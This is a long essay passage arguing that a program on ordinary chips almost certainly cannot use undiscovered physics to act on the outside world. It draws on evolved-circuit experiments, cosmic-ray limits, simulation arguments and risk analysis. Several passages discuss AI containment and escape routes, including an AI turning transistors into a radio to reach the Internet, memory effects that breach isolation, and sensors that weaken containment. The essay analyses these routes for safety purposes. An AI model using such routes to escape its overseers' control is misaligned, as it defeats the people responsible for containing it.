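The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the opposite view in programming terms on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Andrej Karpathy*, 2022). He thought it possible that physics has "exploits", and that some crazy arrangement of a quantum system might produce the equivalent of a buffer overflow. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold. The surplus spills into neighbouring memory and may replace something important there. An attacker who chooses the surplus data carefully can take over the machine.

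According to premise 3, physics has no passwords of this kind. In the Core Theory, the same formula applies at every place and time, and each field responds only to the fields at the same point and immediately around it. Whether the transistors near an electron hold part of a prime number or part of a holiday photograph, they affect it only through the fields that their charges produce. A pattern that stretches across the whole chip can therefore act only through its effects at each point, where the energies and fields are ones physicists have already tested.

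Patterns matter within known physics. A singer who holds the right note can shatter a glass because each push arrives in time with the glass's own vibration, and a well-timed sequence of switching could set up a resonance in a chip's wiring. So premise 3 allows for new consequences of known laws. Premise 3 would be false if the laws themselves changed when certain large patterns occurred. Nobody can prove that this never happens, but there is no evidence that it does, and Karpathy didn't offer any. He was also talking about a specially arranged quantum system, which is much more than a processor running unusual code.

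*Rich domain*, an Alignment Forum entry on AI safety, calls a domain rich if there are too many possible strategies for people to search and the known mechanics don't easily give absolute limits on what can happen. According to its draft notes, designers should assume that a smarter system would find the tiniest loophole in their reasoning. The notes add that because of gravity "everything interacts with everything".

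That is true, but the size of the effect can be calculated. A processor that draws 300 watts at 0.8 volts and runs at three billion clock ticks a second moves about 800 billion electrons per tick, with a total mass of 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ kilograms. If those electrons appeared from nowhere a metre away from a marble floating in space, their gravity would move the marble about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres in ten seconds, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton. Even this exaggerates the effect, since the electrons only shift from one part of the chip to another. An interaction can exist in principle and still be useless to every possible strategy, and when the force is known, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to show this.

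### How a chip loses small effects

Even if some new effect did act on a chip, a program would have to detect it before using it.

A chip's noise margin is the largest disturbance that a wire can carry without any risk that the next gate misreads it. On the illustrative 0.8-volt chip, with its thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 volts, the margins are

$$0.3-0=0.3\ \text{V for a zero},\qquad0.8-0.5=0.3\ \text{V for a one}.$$

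The random motion of electrons, called thermal noise, makes the voltage on every wire jitter. If C is the wire's capacitance, the typical size of the jitter is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{kT}{C}}=\sqrt{\frac{4.1\times10^{-21}\ \text{J}}{10^{-15}\ \text{F}}}\approx0.002\ \text{V}.$$

The margin is 150 times larger than the thermal noise, so that noise alone would essentially never flip a bit. If each gate passes on a tenth of a small voltage disturbance, a disturbance of 0.1 volts shrinks to a millionth of a volt after five gates.

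Suppose an unknown force shifts every voltage on the chip by one part in a million. That shift, 0.8 microvolts, is almost 400,000 times smaller than the margin. The processor would give the same answers with or without the force, and a program that read every bit in the machine could not detect it.

Premise 4 has some exceptions. A program can time its own operations, although a one-degree change in room temperature alters the speed of the gates by far more than one part in a million. Many processors have a random number generator that amplifies electrical noise, which makes that small part of the chip sensitive to weak effects, but its circuits usually scramble the result before any program can read it. Many servers also count the memory errors they correct. Cosmic rays cause some of these errors, which are more common at high altitude. A program with the error counts and locations of thousands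 of machines might infer that something from the sky causes some of the errors.

So ordinary hardware does work as a particle detector, but an extremely poor one. A cosmic-ray particle flips a bit by releasing thousands of electrons at once, which is enough to overcome the noise margin. The fifth forces that experiments still allow are far too weak to do anything similar.

### A search with nothing to guide it

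A program that can't derive the effect from theory might try instructions at random and see what happens. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, so the number of different one-kilobyte programs is

$$2^{8192}\approx10^{2466}.$$

A million computers that each tested a billion programs a second would have tested about 4 × 10³² since the Big Bang. A search might not have to test every possible program, because it needs only one that works and there might be many. The time it takes depends on how common they are. If one in 10⁴⁰ worked, the million computers would still need about 20 million times the age of the universe.

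A search through this many possibilities can still succeed if it gets feedback on partial progress. A lock with ten dials has ten billion combinations, and a thief who learns nothing until the lock opens may have to try all of them. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief needs at most a hundred tries. Training a neural network also depends on feedback that distinguishes nearly right answers from wrong ones.

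If premise 4 holds, a program that comes close to triggering new physics on its chip produces the same bits as one that comes nowhere near it. Every failure scores zero, so the scores can't guide a search toward the effect.

One set of experiments shows how much difference partial credit makes to a search, and what a search with partial credit can find in a chip.

### Thompson's tone detector

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small blocks of circuitry whose functions and connections the user can set. He let a computer choose the settings for a ten-by-ten corner of these blocks, or cells. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours. The settings took up 1,800 bits in total.

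The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock or a large capacitor would have made this easy by timing the waves, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves it had to measure, and many people thought the task was impossible.

The search began with 50 random settings. The computer loaded each one into the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of sound in random order, and measured the output. It copied the best setting unchanged into the next generation. It filled the other 49 places with combinations of good settings, each with two or three random changes on average.

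Thompson measured the output with an integrator, an analogue circuit outside the chip that added up the output voltage over a whole burst. If iₜ is its reading for burst t, the score was

$$\text{score}=\frac1{10}\left|\,k_1\!\!\sum_{1\ \text{kHz bursts}}\!\! i_t\;-\;k_{2}\!\!\sum_{10\ \text{kHz bursts}}\!\! i_t\,\right|.$$

The constants k₁ and k₂ are nearly equal. Thompson chose them so that a circuit that only copied its input to its output would score zero, because otherwise the search got stuck on such circuits.

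With this formula, a setting that made the average voltage slightly different for the two tones scored higher than one that didn't. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when he checked only whether the output counted as a logical one or zero. The chip and the task were hard enough in both cases, but the new formula also measured voltage differences that digital logic normally ignores.

The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that Thompson thought would look "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. The last visible faults disappeared at around generation 4,100, and he stopped at 5,000. In two to three weeks, the search had tested roughly 250,000 of about 10⁵⁴² possible settings.

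Thompson then fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could without harming the circuit. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Fixing one cell whose output was not connected to anything made the circuit perform much worse. He suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling, interference that chip designers normally try to suppress.

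The circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. During evolution, the chip's case was at about 31 °C, give or take five degrees. Thompson heated it to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, and at both temperatures the output began to flicker. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation did almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

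### The same experiment on newer chips

Manufacturers discontinued Thompson's type of chip and began encrypting the settings files of its successors, which stalled this kind of research for about two decades. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter revived it in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), using a cheap modern FPGA whose settings format others had worked out.

The same hand-made oscillator ran at 9.50, 9.91, 9.54 and 9.37 megahertz on four copies of the chip, so supposedly identical chips differed by up to 6%. Another circuit was evolved on one chip to produce a set number of pulses per second. It gave no output on two other chips and ran at around 30 kilohertz on another. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency enormously until the output died, and the circuit recovered when the chip cooled.

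This search, too, needed a starting point with a nonzero score. Most random settings scored exactly zero, so the researchers tried settings until they found one that didn't, which usually took a few dozen attempts. Someone looking for a new force on a chip can't expect to find a faint version of it in the first few dozen programs.

### The evolved radio

The best-known example came from a related attempt to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator using ten transistors and no capacitors, described in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002). Layzell had built a board of programmable switches that could connect the transistors in a huge number of ways. A computer set the switches, measured the output and bred new designs from the best ones.

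An oscillator made of transistors hardly ever appears by chance, so Layzell also rewarded circuits for producing any signal at all, including noise. If a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency, and k a constant, the score for any frequency above 60 hertz was

$$\text{score}=a+k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\big(f_{\text{target}}-|f_{\text{target}}-f|\big).$$

The fraction compares the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 readings, so a steady signal does better than a wandering one.

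Ten of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits had high scores, but on an oscilloscope they showed only a weak, unsteady signal of 10 to 50 millivolts. They were amplifying radio waves from the computers in the laboratory instead of oscillating, and those waves stayed steady during the two milliseconds of each test. The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms kept the signal from draining away. When someone held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

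Some of the other designs worked only with the oscilloscope plugged in, because a tiny current had to flow through it. Some of the genuine oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and started again only after the computer reset the switches in their original order. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by up to 30%.

Layzell's group also simulated one of the oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, but the simulated version didn't oscillate. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could never have produced the radio, because its programmers would have had to include the radio waves in advance, and nobody would have thought to. The search found the radio waves because it tested physical circuits in a room where those waves were present.

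### What the strange circuits show

Yudkowsky says intelligence is no help against a competent tic-tac-toe player, except that a program might modulate some transistors to form a wireless radio, escape onto the Internet, and pay a bystander to punch the opponent.

The evolved radio supports part of this. The experimenters thought they had specified the task completely, but a simple search with no knowledge of physics found a physical route to a high score that they had overlooked. An AI that looked for such routes on purpose would presumably find more. The evolved circuit only received signals. The experiments with ordinary computers show that sending them is possible too, but a wireless router ignores radio noise that doesn't follow its protocol. To escape this way, an AI would need either a signal precise enough for the router to accept or a receiver that somebody has prepared.

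The experiments also depended on hardware that doesn't satisfy the argument's first and last premises. An ordinary program can't rewire its processor, but these searches could rewire their circuits, including in feedback loops that digital designers forbid. And an instrument outside the circuit turned small changes in voltage into a score. The experiments gave no reason to doubt premises 2 and 3, since Thompson's chip ran on 5 volts and all the researchers' proposed explanations involve stray capacitance, shared power lines or radio waves.

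Nobody fully understood Thompson's circuit, but that is poor evidence for a new physical law. Three years later, engineers who had probed it in detail still couldn't say exactly how it measured the length of a wave. Their best guess was that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged. The designers ignored many known effects that are strong, while any new force with a range of a few nanometres or more must be at least 10²⁵ times weaker than the electrical force. A search that rewards whatever works will find the strong effects first. If a soldering iron on the next bench can disturb a circuit, that sort of disturbance will swamp anything so weak.

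More importantly, a search can use a physical effect that it has no model of and its designers don't understand. The argument that an AI would first need a theory of the effect is therefore weak when the AI can experiment on the device directly. However, the resulting design may fail on another chip or at a higher temperature. To solve this, Thompson proposed testing each design on about ten chips at different temperatures, which would take more equipment and make it harder for the search to rely on the quirks of one chip.

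Ordinary computers also have unmodelled properties. For example, software can disturb neighbouring memory cells that it has no permission to change. Such effects matter for containment because they can let a program reach data or other programs that its designers meant to keep separate. They make a computer less secure, but they don't let it exert force on the objects around it.

### Adding a sensor or an instrument

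The four premises describe ordinary hardware, and it doesn't take much extra equipment to break some of them:

| What somebody attaches | What changes |
|---|---|
| A camera, microphone or voltmeter | Premise 4 fails, because the program receives graded measurements of the outside world |
| An FPGA or adjustable analogue circuits | Premise 1 fails, because the program can build new circuits; premise 4 fails too if it can measure their voltages |
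| A particle accelerator or a very powerful laser | Premise 2 may fail, because energies or fields can go beyond those on any chip |

No equipment on this list affects premise 3, which is a claim about nature.

A program with access to a phone's camera could observe muons with billions of times the energy of anything on its chip, though it couldn't choose when they arrive or where they go. If someone covers the lens, a muon that passes through the sensor can leave a bright dot or streak in the dark image, and physicists have used phones this way to detect cosmic rays. At one muon per square centimetre per minute, a typical phone would detect one every few minutes.

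Sensors don't have to be part of the original design. Bird and Layzell compare their radio to a device that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. He put platinum electrodes in a dish of iron salt solution and passed a current through it. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it was weak. Pask gave the device more current when it responded the way he wanted, and in about half a day the threads could distinguish a tone of 50 hertz from one of 100. He grew others that responded to magnetism or acidity. The device had no microphone, but the threads were sensitive to vibration, heat and chemistry from the start. Unlike the threads, the transistors in a processor have a fixed function, and their designers work hard to make them insensitive to everything else.

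Ensuring that premises 1 and 4 hold for a particular computer therefore requires checking its hardware. Some servers contain FPGAs, and almost every laptop has a camera and a microphone. Premise 2 is easier to satisfy, since equipment such as a particle accelerator would have to be connected deliberately.

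## Whether a more intelligent system would find what physicists have missed

The case against new physics on a chip depends on what physicists have tested and what engineers understand, and a much more intelligent system might notice something that both have overlooked. People would then be like a chimpanzee that feels safe in its tree only because it can't imagine a ladder or an arrow, an example from Scott Alexander's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

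The chimp goes wrong by treating "I can't think of a way" as "there is no way". A law of physics is a different kind of claim, because it limits every method, including those nobody has thought of. Lifting a 70-kilogram hunter ten metres takes at least

$$mgh=70\times9.8\times10\approx6{,}900\ \text{J}.$$

The hunter's muscles supply this energy on a ladder, and fuel supplies it in a helicopter. A chimp that knew the formula would still be astonished by a helicopter, but it could be sure that no helicopter would rise without a source of energy.

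The arrow is a more awkward case because it kills the chimp without lifting anybody. The formula correctly limits lifting, but a chimp would be wrong to rely on it for protection from arrows. People can make the same mistake by treating a proof that a chip can't push on distant matter as protection against a program that talks a guard into opening a door.

The ladders, arrows and helicopters that humans can use to reach the chimp all obey physical laws that already held in its tree. We could learn something about the laws themselves from this comparison only if humans had reached the chimp by switching off gravity. Humans may still lack some important concept, as the chimp lacks the concept of energy. Whether that matters for a computer chip depends on how thoroughly people have tested the conditions inside one.

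### Locating photographs

Alexander writes that he first felt like the chimp when he watched OpenAI's o3 model work out where people had taken their photographs. The writer Kelsey Piper had shown it a picture of a beach, and it had correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Some readers suspected that it had used location data hidden in the file or traced her Internet address. For his own test, Alexander took screenshots of his pictures and saved them again in a drawing program to remove any hidden data, then mirrored them, which made them harder to match with Google's street photographs.

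The model's most impressive answer was the patch of rocks in Nepal, for which it gave a margin of eight kilometres. A circle of that radius covers about 200 square kilometres, and the Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so picking out the right circle takes

$$\log_2\frac{149{,}000{,}000}{200}\approx19.5\ \text{bits}$$

of information. A photograph contains millions of bits. If some 20 bits' worth of detail depends on the place, no law of physics stands in the way. The answer is astonishing because people are poor judges of how much of that detail a picture of rocks contains.

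Other answers were much worse. When Alexander added that his picture of the Mekong dated from 2008, o3 moved the river from fourth to first among its guesses, but chose a stretch more than a thousand miles from the right one. It had also failed to locate his former house in Michigan from a close-up of the lawn, and when he showed it a picture of the whole house, it guessed Minnesota.

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* collects further tests by readers. One reader tried ten pictures. The model identified the exact holiday resort in Costa Rica and came within a kilometre in Jerusalem, but placed a scene from central Illinois in Japan. The reader concluded that the model does best in places tourists often photograph, and Alexander thought this was the most useful rule anyone had suggested. Another reader, Daniel Kang, thought OpenAI had probably trained o3 on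 this task. Alexander found that plausible, but noted that models with less of that kind of training did almost as well.

The gap between o3 and the best human players was also small. Willison (2025) describes a five-round match in which o3 narrowly beat Sam Patterson, a strong player. The model was closer in only two rounds, but by large enough margins to win the match.

Alexander's conclusion that o3 uses clues people can understand relies partly on the model's own explanations. A researcher at Georgia Tech suspects that such models recognise the place first and look for supporting evidence afterwards, since some of the features they mention aren't in the picture. The real clues may therefore be stranger than grass and sky, but they still reached the camera as ordinary light. The test is a good reason to distrust intuitions about what a program can infer, but it isn't evidence about whether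 light obeys unknown laws.

### Feats that only look like magic

In *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, the pseudonymous blogger Expertium concedes that no amount of intelligence can override the fundamental laws of physics, but argues that people call feats "magic" even when they break none of those laws. For example, the artist Stephen Wiltshire drew a 19-foot panorama of New York after 20 minutes in a helicopter, reportedly with the right number of windows. Magnus Carlsen has played chess blindfolded against ten people. The FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender, using only a telephone.

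Readers were less impressed by some of these examples. Strong chess players learn to picture the board anyway, and a robber surrounded by police has good reasons to give up. Joaquín Guzmán, the drug trafficker and another of Expertium's examples, had a brother to run the business and cash to bribe the guards. One reader gave the example of Sergey Nechayev, a Russian revolutionary who won over his prison guards by talking to them and used them to contact allies outside. Another argued that an AI could have all these abilities at once and use them many times in parallel, which no person can do.

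An ordinary camera could have recorded the same windows that Wiltshire drew, and Nechayev's guards carried his messages on foot. These examples make it more plausible that a clever program could get help from people, but they are not evidence about undiscovered physical forces.

One reader rejected Expertium's concession, arguing that the formulas people have written down almost certainly don't match nature's real laws, and that even thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, might be an artefact of human models. The suspicion is reasonable, because physicists have replaced their basic theories several times. Whether it helps a program depends on how much the new theories' predictions differed from the old ones.

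### Uranium in a drawer

At the start of 1896, physicists knew of two forces, gravity and electromagnetism. By March, Henri Becquerel had recorded the effects of a third, the weak force, when uranium salts darkened a photographic plate he had wrapped in paper and left in a drawer.

In *On the rays emitted by phosphorescence*, Henri Becquerel described wrapping a photographic plate in two sheets of thick black paper, putting a crust of uranium salt on top and leaving it in the sun for several hours. The developed plate showed the outline of the crust. Becquerel thought sunlight made the salt give off rays that could pass through paper. When the weather turned cloudy, he put some plates away in a drawer with the salt still in place. He developed them on 1 March, expecting faint images, and found strong ones. When he repeated the experiment in a closed box, five hours in the dark were enough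 to produce an image. The salt's visible glow dies away within a hundredth of a second, so it couldn't have caused the images.

The thick paper around Becquerel's photographic plates stopped most of what uranium itself emits. The plates darkened mainly because of electrons from the beta decay of elements that uranium turns into, and physicists later traced beta decay to the weak force. Becquerel's simple equipment had therefore revealed a new force, and a modern computer is far more elaborate.

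A processor is a poor substitute for his uranium and photographic plate, however. The uranium emitted electrons with energies of up to about two million electronvolts, roughly a million times that of a photon of visible light. The plate accumulated their effects over days, while a chip's logic discards small disturbances billions of times a second.

Around 1860, Abel Niépce de Saint-Victor had already noticed that uranium salts affect photographic plates in the dark, but hardly anyone followed it up. Someone who took his reports seriously might have discovered radioactivity decades earlier, which gives some support to the idea that a more intelligent system could find what physicists have missed by reading existing work better.

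In 1956, physicists assumed that the laws of nature treat left and right alike. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang went through the published experiments and realised that none had tested this for the weak force. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues then cooled radioactive cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, lined up its nuclei with a magnetic field, and found that they emitted more electrons in one direction than in the other, which showed that the weak force does not treat left and right alike. An AI that had read every physics paper might be excellent at finding such gaps, but it would still need somebody to do the experiments.

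### What later theories kept

A new theory normally has to reproduce what the old one got right. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) calls a theory adequate if it predicts the features that matter as precisely as the task requires. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes but fails badly for electrons in atoms. Engineers still use it to design bridges, even though relativity and quantum mechanics have explained where it fails.

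Thermodynamics is a good example of a result that outlived its theory. In 1824, Sadi Carnot worked out that the temperatures between which an engine runs limit its efficiency. He relied on the idea that heat is a fluid, which physicists later abandoned, but they kept the limit. In modern terms, with temperatures measured from absolute zero, the share of heat that an engine can turn into work is at most

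$$1-\frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}.$$

An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and gives it off at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of that heat into work, and this limit held even when physicists were wrong about what heat is.

Lord Kelvin greatly underestimated the age of the Earth, mainly because he described its interior wrongly, and a better thinker could have corrected that error with the laws already in the textbooks. He assumed that the planet had been cooling since it was molten, and calculated from its temperature that this had taken 20 to 40 million years. The right answer is about 4.5 billion. Ord and colleagues blame the theory of the time, which didn't include radioactivity or the heat it produces. But geophysicists have found that this omission mattered less than Kelvin's assumption that the interior was a solid that only conducts heat. Hot rock in fact circulates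 slowly and brings heat up from below. Kelvin's former assistant John Perry objected in 1895, before anyone knew of radioactivity, that an interior which carried heat better would allow a much greater age.

The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, made an error of the same kind. They predicted an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium in the fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The designers were experts working on a dangerous experiment with physics they understood. A more intelligent system could plausibly find many such oversights.

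Quantum mechanics is the hardest case for anyone who trusts that tested physics will hold, because it replaced classical physics at everyday energies, such as those of chemistry and visible light. But measurements at those energies had already contradicted classical physics. By 1900, physicists knew that warming diamond at room temperature takes much less heat than the theory predicted. Carroll's case for the Core Theory rests partly on the fact that no comparable conflict is known today.

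People can also be wrong about what they have measured. For more than 30 years, biologists thought humans had 48 chromosomes, when they have 46. Physicists are less likely to make that kind of mistake about electrons and light, because they don't depend on one kind of observation. Atomic clocks, lasers and transistors would go wrong in different ways if the theory behind them were noticeably inaccurate at everyday energies.

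Past revolutions in physics are a good reason to expect more new laws, but not to expect one at room temperature and less than a volt, where physicists and engineers have tested their theories most often. Even the discovery that nature distinguishes left from right, which overturned a principle almost everyone believed, changed nothing a chemist could notice in a test tube.

### If the universe is itself a program

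A stranger possibility is that the universe is itself a simulation. If so, it might have bugs, and a clever enough program might exploit them, as simulated creatures have exploited errors in their simulators.

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, gives the best-known reason to take the idea seriously. He assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, and that an advanced civilisation could afford to simulate its ancestors many times over. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations that get that far, f_I the fraction of those that want to run such simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

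$$f_{\text{sim}}=\frac{f_Pf_IN}{f_Pf_IN+1}.$$

If both fractions were one in a hundred and N were a million, about 99% of such people would be simulated. Bostrom concludes only that almost no civilisation gets that far, or almost none wants to run the simulations, or almost everyone like us lives in one.

Yampolskiy (2022), in *Hacking the Simulation*, argues that since nobody can contain a superintelligent AI forever, people should be able to escape from a simulated universe, at least with such an AI's help. But a contained AI usually has a person to talk to or a machine to control, because otherwise it would be useless to its owners. A LessWrong reader discussing *How to Escape From the Simulation*, the journal version of the paper, pointed out that our universe shows no sign of input or feedback from outside it.

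### A test with cosmic rays

Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, looked for a trace that a simulation of our universe might leave. Physicists already simulate the force that holds atomic nuclei together, in boxes a few times the width of a proton. They replace continuous space with a grid of points, and halving the spacing between points multiplies the computation required by about 64. Beane and colleagues assumed that anyone simulating our universe would use a cubic grid too, with an early, simple version of the method.

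Such a grid has preferred directions. If b is its spacing, and we choose units in which the speed of light and Planck's constant drop out, the energy E of a massless particle depends on the three components of its momentum k as follows:

$$\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{bE}{2}\right)=\sin^2\!\left(\frac{bk_x}{2}\right)+\sin^2\!\left(\frac{bk_y}{2}\right)+\sin^2\!\left(\frac{bk_z}{2}\right).$$

At low energies this is almost exactly the usual rule, in which energy is proportional to momentum and direction doesn't matter. At high energies it differs, because no squared sine can exceed 1. The particle's energy can be at most about 1.8/b when its momentum is along one axis of the grid, and about 2.6/b when its momentum is along the long diagonal of a cube.

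Cosmic rays become very rare at around 10²⁰ eV. The usual explanation is that more energetic protons lose energy when they hit the faint microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang. Since particles reach that energy, the spacing of any grid of this kind must be no more than about 10⁻²⁷ metres, or a trillionth of the width of a proton. If the grid caused the cutoff, the most energetic cosmic rays should arrive in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube, which no observatory has reported.

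The absence of a pattern can't show that the universe isn't simulated because, as Beane and colleagues say, a finer grid or a better method would hide the effect. Their formula also implies that a chip could reveal very little about such a grid, since the difference between the two directions would be about one part in 10⁴¹ for visible light.

### Bugs that the inhabitants can't reach

Even if the cubic pattern turned up, it would reveal a rule of the program that nobody inside could change. Beane and colleagues mention another possible trace, which would be a real error. Physicists describe the accelerating expansion of the universe with a very small number called the cosmological constant. The simulators might have meant this number to be zero and got a rounding error instead. Astronomers inside the simulation could measure the error but would have no way to use it.

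A bug is useful only if events inside the world can trigger it. Ord and colleagues mention an error in a standard search routine of the programming language Java, which went unnoticed for nine years because it appears only with very long lists. The routine adds two positions in the list to find the midpoint between them. If the list has more than about a billion entries, the sum can be too large for the number format. If a simulated world used this routine to look up its objects and never contained more than a million of them, no inhabitant could trigger the bug, however intelligent.

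A bug that inhabitants can trigger might just crash their world. To gain physical capability, they would need a bug whose results they could predict and control, and they would need the simulators not to interfere. Bostrom suggests that simulators could edit the memory of anyone who noticed an anomaly, or go back a few seconds and rerun the world without it.

A processor might be an especially bad place to look for what physicists have missed. In Bostrom's account, simulators could save work by filling in microscopic details only when somebody observes them. But he thinks they may have to simulate computers continuously, down to individual logic elements, because people can check the results. A program inside the simulation would then run on logic that the simulators had taken particular care over, possibly with no simulated electrons underneath.

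### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

These considerations make it very unlikely that a program could use new physics through its own chip, but any argument for that conclusion may contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues show how to allow for one. Let X be the event that a program on ordinary hardware uses new physics to control matter outside it, and let A mean that the argument against X is sound. Then

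$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid\text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

The vertical bar means "given that". An argument from physics can at best give the first factor, the probability of X if the argument is right.

As an illustration, suppose the argument puts the chance of X at one in a trillion, or 10⁻¹². Suppose also that it has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and that X would have one chance in a thousand of happening if it were. These numbers aren't estimates. They give

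$$P(X)=10^{-12}\times0.999+10^{-3}\times10^{-3}\approx10^{-6}.$$

Nearly all of the resulting one in a million comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. The other rows of this table, which are equally illustrative, show which numbers matter:

| Chance of X if the argument is sound | Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of X if it is flawed | Total chance of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
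| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹¹ |

Making the physics a thousand times more convincing, as in the second row, changes nothing. Looking for mistakes helps more.

One in a thousand is not too high an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. A longer argument is also more likely to contain a mistake. If Carroll's six steps and the four premises about chips each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 1%.

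The chance of X if the argument is flawed is much harder to judge, and the table shows that it can matter more than anything else. Most flaws wouldn't give a program any new power. titotal's calculation about the two apples contained a numerical error, but its conclusion still held. The premise that a program chooses only which transistors switch is slightly false, because some software can change the supply voltage. For X to happen, the flaw would have to conceal a real effect that transistors switching on a chip could trigger, that the program could detect, and that could be controlled. If each of these four conditions had a one in a hundred chance of being met, given the ones before it, their combined chance would be the 10⁻⁸ in the last row.

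A more intelligent program could be much better at detecting an effect that physicists have missed and learning to control it, but its intelligence can't make the effect exist. However intelligent the program is, its chance of success can't exceed the chance that there is such an effect to find.

### The collider safety case

Ord and colleagues developed their method for a similar problem, the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State was that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary atoms into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Its main evidence was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars.

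The collider's safety analysis took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step adds up to about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the analysis had treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence of safety than it is. Even if such disasters were common, anyone able to study the question would be on a planet that had escaped them. Their corrected estimate of the risk, below 10⁻¹² per year, was even lower than the original.

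The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was that it would make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against this, and an error in one would not invalidate the others. Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that got stuck in the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

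According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster, but Mangano mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. No human argument is reliable enough to justify acting on such a number. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the total risk to 6.5 billion people had to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety report had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a figure that low. They wanted more work done before anyone treated the report as settling the question.

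The case against new physics on a chip also rests on two separate arguments. The limits on new forces come from particle physics and astronomy, while the claim that a program couldn't notice a tiny effect comes from electronics. A mistake in one argument needn't affect the other. An unknown effect strong enough to flip bits would defeat both, but it should also cause computer errors that engineers can't explain. Engineers investigate such errors, as they did when alpha particles from chip packaging caused them.

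### When a tiny probability should change a decision

If any flawed argument leaves a small chance of disaster, it may seem that people should avoid doing almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses how to respond to warnings of catastrophe, connects this worry with Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which somebody demands action by claiming a tiny chance of enormous harm. It dismisses the objection for AI because people's estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for AI risk as a whole, but it doesn't cover new physics on ordinary chips, where the probability is tiny on any of the numbers above.

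Ord and colleagues reply that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Similarly, an engineer who wants to protect a data centre against an unknown force has no reason to think that a lead wall would block the force instead of strengthening it. The engineer does know that metal shielding blocks radio waves and that a filter on the power line smooths out signals in the current.
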